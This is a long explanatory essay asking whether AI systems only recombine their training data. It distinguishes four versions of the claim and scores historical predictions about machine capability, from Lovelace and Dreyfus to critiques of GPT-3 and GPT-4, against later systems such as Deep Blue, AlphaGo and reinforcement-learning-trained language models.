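# Does AI Only Recombine Its Training Data? The Claim, the Predictions and the Evidence

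## What the claim says and what would count against it

The recombination claim is that an AI system can only retrieve or rearrange its training data, the text, images or other examples its developers built it from. The idea is older than AI. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything. Since 2020 people have made the claim mostly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It comes up in disputes about art and copyright, and in arguments about how far AI can go, since a system that only rearranges old material should never get beyond what people have already written.

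The best-known wording of the claim comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They called a language model "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by probabilities ("stochastic" means governed by chance) and without reference to meaning.

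They argued that training data contains only form, the written marks, and none of the intentions behind them, a case Bender had already made with Alexander Koller in 2020. Readers, they said, cannot help treating fluent text as the work of someone who means something by it, so they themselves supply the coherence they find in a model's output. They worried mainly that biased or abusive text would reach readers who took it for the word of an accountable speaker. People now apply the phrase "stochastic parrot" to models that differ substantially from those of 2021, as Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*.

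### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in stages. In next-token training, they cut a very large collection of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and run a program that predicts each token from the ones before it. After each round of predictions, a procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text. The researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows a base model treating an instruction as a passage to complete instead of carrying it out.

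The 2021 definition fits a base model best. Nearly every model the public uses has gone through further training, called post-training. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs and the training procedure makes those that score well more likely. The score can come from a separate reward model, which learns to predict how people rank thousands of answers, or from checking whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs.

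DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, shows how much the checking method can do. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated), DeepSeek took a base model, skipped the human-written examples, and rewarded only correct answers in the required format. During training, the model's outputs began to include checks of earlier steps and changes of approach, with phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider". The outputs were also hard to read and mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore added thousands of examples written in a conversational style and alternated supervised training with reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

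Next-token training rewards a model for matching what people wrote, while reinforcement learning on checked answers rewards it for being right, whether or not anyone ever wrote down the steps. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has long stressed this difference between imitating people and learning from results. The recombination claim therefore needs more support than "it was trained to imitate, therefore it can only imitate" once training includes something other than imitation. The philosophical paper *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) concludes that models which work through problems in steps are no longer mere stochastic parrots, although it grants that they still lack explicit grounding in the real world. The change in training matters more over time because developers increasingly get their improvements from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety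 Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

One serious reply is that reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model already produces, so it may just make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews the evidence on both sides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way easily beat their base models on a single try, but that the base models often caught up when they got many tries. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two operations separately and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them to chain the two. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that, in the worst case, any post-training method that learns from outcome scores may need exponentially many of them to improve much on the base model.

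Qu's own small experiment used strings of five digits and two operations. One moved every digit one place to the left, with the first going to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Three small language models learned each operation separately and carried out both almost perfectly. Asked to chain two to four operations, they solved none of 150 problems, even with 64 tries at each. Reinforcement learning then did nothing for two of the models, but the third, Google's Gemma-3-1B, went from zero to 48% correct on the first try. According to the training logs, it improved because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began. So the method did need a lucky success to work on, as the sceptics say, but from those few successes the model learned to solve about half of the problems outside the training set. It is hard to say whether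 that skill was "already there" without a definition of what that would mean.

### Four versions of the claim

People who say that AI only recombines can mean at least four things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

According to the *copying version* of the claim, a model's output is mostly text or images reproduced from its training data. A chatbot quoting Wikipedia word for word would be an example, as would an image generator returning Monet's *The Water Lily Pond*. *What does it mean that AI is “remixing existing work”?*, a post on Freethought Blogs, acknowledges that both happen. The cause is memorization, in which a model stores particular training passages and can reproduce them. A few striking copies don't establish the copying version, though, because it is about most of the output. Researchers could test it by searching the training data for passages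 from a large, ordinary sample of a model's writing. If most of them are not there, the copying version is false for that model. This test is often hard to run because many companies keep their training data private.

According to the *stitching version*, which is closest to the 2021 definition, the output consists of fragments joined by surface statistics, with no internal model of the subject. Bender and her co-authors pointed to comprehension tests on which language models had scored well by exploiting accidental cues in the wording, as researchers showed by removing the cues. The stitching version predicts this behavior. It would be refuted if a language model followed the meaning of an instruction when the surface statistics favored a different output.

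Zimmerman and colleagues built such tasks out of invented languages, which they described to five models without giving examples. In one task, they collected pairs of letters that are rare in English. They asked for an ordinary story, for an ordinary story after showing the list of pairs, and for a story in a new language whose word parts were those pairs. A model that merely echoes its prompt should use the rare pairs about equally often whenever the prompt includes the list. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rare pairs made up a median of 0.2% of all letter pairs when the prompt only displayed the list, and 57% when it asked for the new language. Four of the five models showed this clear gap. The exception was Llama, the one included as a base model, whose stories in the new language were not reliably different from those it wrote after merely seeing the list. Llama did better on another task, which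 required a second, irrelevant verb after each ordinary one. The evidence against the stitching version is therefore weakest for the kind of model that the 2021 paper was about. However, none of the five was among the strongest models of 2026, and when the question is whether something is possible at all, an older model's success is stronger evidence than its failure.

According to the *familiar-task version*, the system succeeds only on problems close to ones in its training data. One reader of the Freethought Blogs post reported in 2025 that ChatGPT, when asked for watches showing three minutes to one, kept drawing them at ten past ten, the time on nearly every watch in advertising photographs. Another described chatbots that played sound chess openings and then blundered or made illegal moves in the middle of the game. These are anecdotes about older systems, but they illustrate well how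 a system can do well where it has plenty of training data and fail on problems slightly outside that range.

The opposite of this pattern is generalization, which means performing correctly on cases that were not in the training data. Correct answers to problems that are not close to any in the training data would refute the familiar-task version, but only under two conditions. The test must be free of contamination, meaning that neither its questions nor their answers were in the training data. "Close" must also be defined before the test, because otherwise a defender could dismiss any success by saying that the problem was close after all.

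Many views fall between these versions. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) describes language models as extrapolating from tendencies in the training data, in a direction that the prompt sets. Its evidence includes base models that fail at abstract reasoning problems until the prompt includes worked examples, and models that handle newly coined expressions that could not have been in the data. If that is right, the stitching version is false, but a mild form of the familiar-task version might still be true, because models may only be able to extrapolate a limited distance from the data.

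Last, the *no-new-ideas version* allows that a system can apply and combine known methods, even in new areas, but denies that it can originate a concept or method. A correct proof of a new theorem by standard techniques would not refute this version, and neither would a long list of solved problems if every solution used existing tools. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) defends it, accepting that language models can prove new theorems from established premises but denying that they can formulate original premises from experience. The paper argues that agents, meaning language models that act through software tools, work with tools that embody the current understanding of a field. In its view, letting agents write their own tools does not help, because what they write still comes from a probability model of human language. Although this argument starts from how the models work, its conclusion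 is about what they can do. The paper also lists results that would count as original, which few sceptics do: a new programming paradigm, an unprecedented artistic style or a novel non-Euclidean geometry. Experts would have to judge whether a given result qualifies.

### How far "recombination" stretches

Every sentence combines existing words, and every proof combines axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If that is enough to count as recombination, the claim is true of language models, but it is equally true of Euclid's proofs. The Freethought Blogs post describes the difficulty in terms of the size of the pieces. A program that took one sentence each from Dickens, Shakespeare and Twain would be regurgitating, while one that took a single word from each would just be using English. Nobody has drawn the boundary between these cases, and it is even harder to draw for neural networks,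 because what a model takes from its data does not come in units a person could recognise, such as words or rectangular pieces of an image. Zimmerman and colleagues, who set out to refute the parrot claim, concede that "pattern matching" has a parallel problem. If patterns can be at any level of abstraction, nearly everything in their own results qualifies.

The usual way to limit the word "recombine" comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) distinguishes three ways in which new and valuable ideas arise. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works inside a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own rules, and finds things that the rules always permitted. Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* compares this to a driver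 turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. Transformational creativity changes the rules. Chemists once thought organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, and Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene was a ring made a whole branch of chemistry conceivable. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classes move 37 by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as exploratory, and relativity theory and non-Euclidean geometry as transformational.

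In these terms, the no-new-ideas version of the claim is that AI systems can combine and explore but cannot transform. A system that could only explore might still do most of the work of a profession. Boden notes that the great majority of what original artists and scientists do is exploration, and that even Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring spaces that their rare transformations had opened.

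The boundary between exploration and transformation is not sharp. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so Boden advises counting small adjustments as exploration and accepts that someone must judge each case. Some theorists go further and treat transformation as exploration one level up, among possible sets of rules. Boden thought machines were capable of transformation. By 2009 some programs already altered their own rules, though they mostly lacked a way to tell which results were worth keeping. She thought combination was the hardest kind for a computer, because picking out the few meaningful combinations takes a vast store of knowledge about the world, whereas people who say that AI "merely" combines have usually assumed it is the easiest.

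She also distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in history. For a language model, testing for the first kind means searching the training data, while testing for the second means asking whether anyone has had the idea before. An output can pass the first test and fail the second, just as a schoolchild can rediscover a known idea.

### Parrot claims that make no prediction

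Some things that people mean by "stochastic parrot" are not about capability. A footnote in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* proposes asking whether a system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. That question is reasonable and matters for law and trust, but a program could settle every open question in mathematics and still not be accountable to anyone. The view that a machine lacks "real" understanding, goals of its own, or consciousness is also not about capability if the person who holds it would keep holding it whatever the machine did. Boden separates the philosophical question of whether a computer could "really" be creative from the factual claim that no computer could even produce work that appears creative. Observation could count against only the factual claim, so the other views give no guidance on what AI will be able to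 do next year.

Other uses of the phrase do make predictions. If a language model were only a table of which words tend to follow which, it should fail wherever the words are unfamiliar. If its competence were a by-product of training with no underlying ability, it should break down on unusual problems. Some critics hold that a model cannot take in anything new because its internal numbers stay fixed after training, which predicts that examples in the prompt should not help. They do help, so the critic can either give up the prediction or say that learning from a prompt is not genuine learning. The second option sounds like the same position but is untestable. Much of the confusion around the phrase comes from shifts like this, which often go unnoticed.

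Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2026 blog post whose title denies that AI is one. She still applies the phrase to language models, but not to the AI systems that developers build on them. She clarifies that models learn by going through text piece by piece and earning a reward for each correct prediction. They are not built to repeat passages verbatim, she says, but they do parrot shorter spans that make a probable continuation. She also defends the phrase as a guard against the common mistake of inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like output.

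Besides the model, an AI system may include a search engine, a program that runs code, or a checker that rejects faulty proofs and has the model try again. If such a system does something new, that counts against the claim that "AI" cannot do so, but not against the same claim about the model alone.

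## Predictions made before language models, 1843 to 2019

People made claims about what machines would never do long before chatbots existed, and enough time has passed to check many of them. Judging them fairly takes care, because the famous ones have changed in the retelling and some were not predictions.

### Scoring rules

Each prediction needs its exact words and date, the test those words imply, the first system to pass that test and when it did so, and a verdict. A prediction that machines cannot do something is *met* if a system later does it, which means the prediction was wrong. It is *not yet met* if no system has done it. It *held* if it had a deadline that passed before any system did it. It is *untestable* if no observation would count against it.

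A remark that existing systems cannot do something gets no verdict, because it implies nothing about later ones. Where the wording is loose, the predictor gets the benefit of the doubt. These are the results for some of the best-known statements:

| Who and when | What machines supposedly could not do | First system to do it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace, 1843 | "Originate anything" (the Analytical Engine) | – | None: about one machine |
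| Jefferson, 1949 | Write a sonnet because of emotions felt | – | Untestable |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Play "even amateur chess" | – | None: about programs of the day |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Make significant progress in chess or go on a digital computer | Deep Blue, 1997, at the latest | Met |
| Levy, 1968 | Beat him at chess within ten years | – | Held |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | Beat anyone at chess without general intelligence | Deep Blue, 1997 | Met |
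| Hofstadter, 1979 | Write beautiful music without emotions | David Cope's program, by 1997 | Met, if listeners are the judges |
| Kasparov, 1988 | Beat a grandmaster before 2000 | Deep Thought, 1988 | Met |
| Kasparov, 1989 | Beat the world chess champion | Deep Blue, 1997 | Met |

The table can't show how often such predictions fail in general, since people like to repeat the ones that failed.

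### Lovelace and Turing

Lovelace made her remark in the notes she added to her translation of an article by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea, published as *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever "we know how to order it to perform". She wanted to prevent exaggerated hopes, but she also warned that people who lose such hopes tend to undervalue what they had overrated.

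In the same notes, Lovelace wrote that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out beforehand, as long as the series of operations was known. She thought it could settle calculations that people kept getting wrong, such as those of the Moon's motion, where published results agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 coefficients. If someone could express the relations between musical notes as operations, it might even compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music". So she expected the engine to produce results that nobody had put in, but she denied that it could discover mathematical truths by itself. That denial is close to the no-new-ideas version of the recombination claim. She was describing one unbuilt machine, though, so this report gives no verdict on her remark.

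Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine later became a claim about all machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing paraphrased her as holding that a machine can *only* do what people tell it to, although he conceded in a footnote that "only" was not in her statement. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines of her day had given her no reason to expect more. But he pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. It could therefore originate something if any digital machine could.

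Turing considered two stronger forms of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything "really new". He answered that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from teaching or well-known general principles. The same difficulty arises in deciding what counts as "recombination", and the claim can't be tested until someone defines "new". The second form, that machines never take us by surprise, is easier to test. Turing reported that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

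Surprise is a poor test of originality. During his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov saw a spark of human intelligence in a strange sacrifice by the computer. According to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, one of the engineers later revealed that the program had failed to settle on a best move and played one at random.

In his better answer, Turing proposed building a simple "child" program and teaching it, partly with a reward signal that would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done. This is the basic idea of reinforcement learning, and he had already tried it on a small scale. He expected that the teacher would often not know what was going on inside the machine, so it would be odd to insist that the machine did only what people knew how to order it to do.

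Turing also answered the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and not "by the chance fall of symbols". Jefferson's condition can't be tested, because no output could show that the machine had felt the emotions. Turing suggested questioning the machine about its sonnet, as examiners question students to check whether they have learnt something "parrot fashion".

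Turing thought that people who said machines would never do some particular thing were generalizing from the machines they had seen, most of which had very little memory.

### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, seems to have made that mistake about chess, but not in the sentence people usually quote. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he wrote that "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". He was mocking a forecast by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon that a computer would be world champion by 1967. That year Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter printed the game with his sentence underneath, without the word "Still". Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction, as Papert (1968) recounts in *The Artificial Intelligence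 of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

Dreyfus was right in that sentence, but a later program, Mac Hack, did play amateur chess. Chess for All Ages (2017) found that it earned provisional US tournament ratings of 1338 and then 1493 in 1967, and that its strongest opponent in one event was rated 2163. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) mentions that Dreyfus later called himself a "rank amateur", so his game against Mac Hack did not test the program's strength.

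He reported that one program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, but retellings have exaggerated his claim. *MacHack Attack*, an article on chess.com, says he asserted that no program could defeat a ten-year-old. A post on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists, says he doubted that a computer could beat even a child.

Dreyfus made his real predictions elsewhere in the same paper, where he sorted intelligent activity into four areas. He thought digital computers could handle two of them, rote association and simple formal problems such as checkers. Complex formal problems, including chess and go, were possible only to a small extent, and everyday activities like understanding language were out of reach. He thought computers were near this boundary, and that significant developments in the two harder areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

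Dreyfus argued that a chess program needs some definition of "danger" to judge a position. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and what stage the game has reached, and some of these things depend on which pieces are in danger. A program with a crude definition plays crudely, but refining the definition makes it circular. People avoid this problem by making their definitions only as precise as each decision requires, which Dreyfus believed a digital computer could not do.

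Papert replied that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that no method could work, and never asked what a computer a million times larger might do. Chess programs got round the problem in roughly that way, by keeping fairly crude definitions and looking further ahead, so many dangers showed up as actual losses a few moves later. Papert also pressed Dreyfus on whether Mac Hack was a "significant development". If it was, the prediction had already failed, and if it was not, the boundary was not so near.

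The argument over chess was settled by the time of Deep Blue, and the argument over go was settled in 2016. Dreyfus's defenders can point out that he quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a machine that works with patterns and vague similarities, which fairly describes the neural networks that later played go. But those networks ran on digital computers, which Dreyfus had said were the obstacle.

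David Levy, a Scottish chess master, did better by setting a deadline. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. *ComputerChess History* reports that in December 1989, after the deadline had passed, he lost all four games to Deep Thought, a chess machine developed at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Did chess need general intelligence?

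In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. Under the heading "Speculation", he answered no. Programs that could do it would not be "exclusively chess players" but generally intelligent, and might say that they were bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. (The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, misquotes the phrase as "exclusively chess programs".)

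Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built the chess computer Deep Thought, report that Garry Kasparov was asked at a press conference in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way." That November, Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game.

Kasparov won both his games against Deep Thought in October 1989. The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989) reported his prediction that machines would beat strong grandmasters in two or three years. He now said they could not beat the world champion, because a computer that could do so could also read the best books and write the best plays, which he considered impossible.

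Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in a match in May 1997. It had already won a single game against him in February 1996, which he called the watershed in Talks at Google's *Garry Kasparov* (2019), but a match is a fairer test of what he said in 1989. Deep Blue could not read a book. Davis, who wrote his review after Kasparov won the 1996 match, noted that it could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?" He called Hofstadter's speculation thoroughly disproved, which was a little early because Deep Blue had not yet won a match. But he thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and finding the machine's weaknesses. Kasparov kept that advantage for about a year, until he lost the 1997 match.

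Hofstadter himself responded in a 2013 profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, by saying "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He learned nothing from it about how people play. This is the "brute force" reply, and it describes Deep Blue accurately. Deep Blue tried out its legal moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, scored the resulting positions and chose the move that led to the best score. Kasparov wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2010 that it searched 200 million positions a second, and that people who had hoped for a machine with human creativity and intuition were disappointed.

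The predictions were still wrong, despite this reply. Hofstadter and Kasparov had both reasoned that beating the champion takes general intelligence, which no mere chess machine would have. Deep Blue won without general intelligence, so they were wrong about what chess requires. Anyone who argues that machines will fail at a task because it needs some human quality has to show that there is no other way to do the task.

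Deep Blue does not fit the recombination claim well either. It had a library of openings taken from human games, but after the opening it mostly searched positions that nobody had reached before, which is exploration in Boden's terms.

### A program that really did recombine

The recombination claim was literally true of one well-known program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, nicknamed Emmy. The American composer David Cope began it in 1981, when he was stuck on an opera. He encoded a set of works by one composer, such as Chopin's mazurkas, and the program cut them into short fragments, often a single beat long. For each fragment it recorded the notes that came next in the original. To write a new piece, it put down one fragment and then looked for another, usually from elsewhere in the set, that began on the recorded notes, so each join was one the composer might have made.

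Emmy also looked for what Cope called signatures, short patterns that recur across a composer's works, and kept them whole. It labelled passages by their role in building and releasing tension, so a new piece could follow the large-scale plan of an old one.

Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that a program would write beautiful music, but "not soon", because it would first need emotions as complex as ours. In 1997 a pianist at the University of Oregon played three pieces in the style of Bach for an audience: one by Bach, one by the computer program Emmy and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The audience voted that Emmy's piece was the real Bach and that Larson's was the computer's.

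In *Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye—And Doing My Best Not to Flinch*, Hofstadter feared that such results meant Chopin, music itself, or the human mind was shallower than he had believed. He was somewhat comforted that Emmy needed a composer's work before it could imitate that composer, and that it never created a style of its own. But this is little comfort if human composers also work largely by rearranging familiar patterns.

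The Oregon test was small and informal, and Cope helped choose which of the program's pieces the public heard. Still, it shows that knowing a program only recombines is not enough to predict whether its output will be poor or whether listeners will notice. The test did not refute the claim that such programs produce no new ideas, since everything distinctive in an Emmy mazurka was Chopin's. Lovelace's guess about music had also come true, roughly under the condition she set.

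### Move 37

After Deep Blue, computers still could not play go well. Go has far more possible moves than chess, and its positions are hard to score by simple rules. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat people at go. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016.

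AlphaGo's developers first trained a neural network to imitate human players by predicting their moves in 30 million positions from human games. Then they had the network play against itself and adjusted it to favor the moves that led to wins. They trained a second network on self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, the program combined both networks with a search through possible continuations.

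On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players conventionally choose the third or fourth. Commentators suspected a mistake. DeepMind's team later found that the network had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo's search, guided by what it had learned from playing itself, selected the move anyway, and AlphaGo won the game.

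Emmy assembled its mazurkas from fragments that people had written, whereas the part of AlphaGo trained to imitate people gave the move almost no chance of being played. A sceptic could still object that AlphaGo had learned from human games. In 2017 DeepMind removed those games from the training. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and random play, learned only from games against itself, and beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none. Sutton has since cited go as a case where learning from self-play beat building in human knowledge. The objection that the machine won by brute force is also weaker for AlphaGo than for Deep Blue, because AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions.

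Move 37 was a legal move in an existing game, so it too was exploration. Because the rules of go settle who has won, AlphaGo could play millions of games and learn from every result, an advantage that few other fields offer. Emmy had no way to tell a good mazurka from a dull one, so Cope had to do that himself.

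## Predictions about language models, 2020 to 2026

Critics of language models often backed their claims with exact questions, which anyone could put to a newer model a few months later. The four verdicts used for the older predictions apply here too, but the kind of system that eventually did the task also matters. In the table below, a system counts as the "same" kind if it learned mainly from next-token training, even if its developers then taught it to follow instructions. It counts as "changed" if they added something that affects how it solves problems, such as reinforcement learning on checked answers, a search through many attempts, or a new way of making images.

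Several people in the table have not appeared earlier in this report. Gary Marcus is a psychologist who often writes with Ernest Davis. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made his claim. Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts are linguists, and their co-author Jeffrey Watumull works on AI. François Chollet was an engineer at Google, Ted Chiang writes science fiction, Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist, and Thomas Wolf co-founded the AI company Hugging Face. Vitor is a blog reader who took a bet.

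| Who and when | What machines supposedly could not do | Version | First system to do it | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | Complete "Three plus five equals", if trained only on text | Stitching | GPT-3, 2020 | Same | Met |
| Marcus and Davis, 2020 | Draw everyday inferences (GPT-3) | Stitching | – | – | None: about one model |
| LeCun, January 2022 | Learn from text that an object on a table moves with it | Stitching | GPT-4, 2023, at the latest | Same | Met |
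| Hofstadter, June 2022 | Notice nonsense questions (GPT-3) | Stitching | – | – | None: about one model |
| Vitor, June 2022 | Draw three of five described scenes by June 2025 | Stitching | ChatGPT 4o, 2025, at the latest | Changed | Met |
| Marcus, 2022 | Overcome hallucinations and bad reasoning by scaling alone | Familiar-task | – | – | Not yet met |
| Marcus, December 2022 | Avoid frequent hallucinations (GPT-4) | Stitching | – | – | Held |
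| Chiang, February 2023 | Write text that OpenAI would want in GPT-4's training data | Copying, loosely | – | – | None: data unpublished |
| Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, March 2023 | Reliably read "John is too stubborn to talk to" | Stitching | GPT-4, 2023 | Same | Met |
| Aaronson's colleagues, 2023 | Generate fundamentally new ideas | No-new-ideas | – | – | Untestable as worded |
| Chollet, June 2024 | Solve the ARC puzzles by scaling alone | Familiar-task | – | – | Not yet met |
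| Wolf, March 2025 | Ask questions nobody has thought of | No-new-ideas | – | – | Not yet met, on a strict reading |
| Marcus, July 2025 | Make simple failures hard to find by the end of 2027 | Familiar-task | – | – | None yet |

### Sums, tables and a stubborn man

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate one of the two people who use it. The octopus does well at small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to build a weapon, the octopus has no useful advice to give.

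In an appendix to "Climbing towards NLU", Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they called the problem "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". OpenAI had already described GPT-3 when they presented the paper in July 2020. GPT-3 was a pure language model in their sense, since it had learned only to predict text, and it answered two-digit additions perfectly after seeing a few worked examples.

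OpenAI also searched GPT-3's training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from its tests and found 17 of them. The model got about 80% of such problems right, so most of its correct answers were not copied from the training data. It still did poorly on longer sums, but the claim was about sums as simple as three plus five.

Yann LeCun made a similar argument about the physical world in a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. If you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were getting this example right.

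OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to accept images, which might explain its correct answer, but later models that take only text answer correctly too. LeCun seems to have wrongly assumed that a model can learn only the facts that someone has stated. Many stories mention spilled coffee and jolted tables, and a model can predict what comes next in them more easily if it has learned how objects behave.

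LeCun kept his wider view. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much information through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. This difference may explain why robots learn slowly, but it can't be used to predict which questions a text-trained model will get wrong. He also told the Big Technology Podcast that there is "absolutely no way" to reach human-level AI by just scaling up language models.

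In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in *The New York Times* on March 8, 2023, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull argued that the predictions of machine learning systems would always be "superficial and dubious", because such systems do not learn the rules that make human languages possible. Their example was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They thought a program might well take it to mean that John won't talk to anyone.

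GPT-4 came out six days later and interprets the sentence correctly. The three had written "may well", so their argument did not depend entirely on the example. They also held that ChatGPT explains nothing about how people acquire language, which may be right however well a model interprets the sentence.

### The GPT-3 failures and what happened to them

Marcus and Davis did the most testing of any of these critics. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they reported six failures. In one, they gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, about a lawyer with stained trousers, GPT-3 wrote that the lawyer wore a bathing suit to court.

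They described the model as performing "something like a massive act of cutting and pasting", and thought it wrote that the drinker had died because similar words often follow phrases such as "You are very thirsty. So you drink it." This is the stitching version of the recombination claim, and it was a reasonable explanation of those answers.

According to their notes, Marcus and Davis wrote the tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) to be difficult and threw out any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 handled well. Of the 157 tests they kept, GPT-3 passed 71, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged anyone from using the set to measure progress.

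In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander used part of it anyway to test the then-current version of GPT-3. His Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* argued that larger models would get rid of such mistakes. GPT-3 answered four of the six published prompts correctly, one questionably and one wrongly.

Marcus and Davis objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never decline. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran 80 examples on a newer version of the model, including those GPT-3 had passed in 2020. The success rate rose only from 45% to 50%. The 2020 version had correctly answered that six frogs, less two, plus three, make seven, but the newer version answered five. The newer version's mistakes were less bizarre, though.

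Nine months after that retest, GPT-4 answered all 15 problems from Alexander's post correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Some readers suspected contamination, since the failures were famous and OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 on the right answers. A blog post, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), had raised the same suspicion a year earlier about a question on spurious correlations. GPT-3 had once answered the question with nonsense about corn and krill, but by the time of the post it gave the same sensible sentence every time.

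One reader of the LessWrong post reworded a couple of Marcus's problems and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the articles about the failures contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so reading them should not have taught a model the right ones. Neither point rules out deliberate patching, but later models have handled so many ordinary stories of this kind, most of them never published, that patching can't be the main explanation for their success.

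Douglas Hofstadter also tested GPT-3 with trick questions. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, a June 2022 essay in *The Economist*, he described how he and a colleague asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. The model supplied a date, which he took as a sign that it had no idea that it had no idea.

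*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* replied by changing the prompt. When the instructions let GPT-3 answer "Yo be real" to silly questions, it could pick them out. Without that option, it had more or less treated every question as one it should answer. Hofstadter had therefore found a failure of the model's default behavior, and one prompt is not enough to show what a model is unable to do.

Hofstadter changed his mind in 2023. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and added "that just shows that I'm naive". One reader noted that a language model does have a kind of loop, because it feeds each word it produces back in as input.

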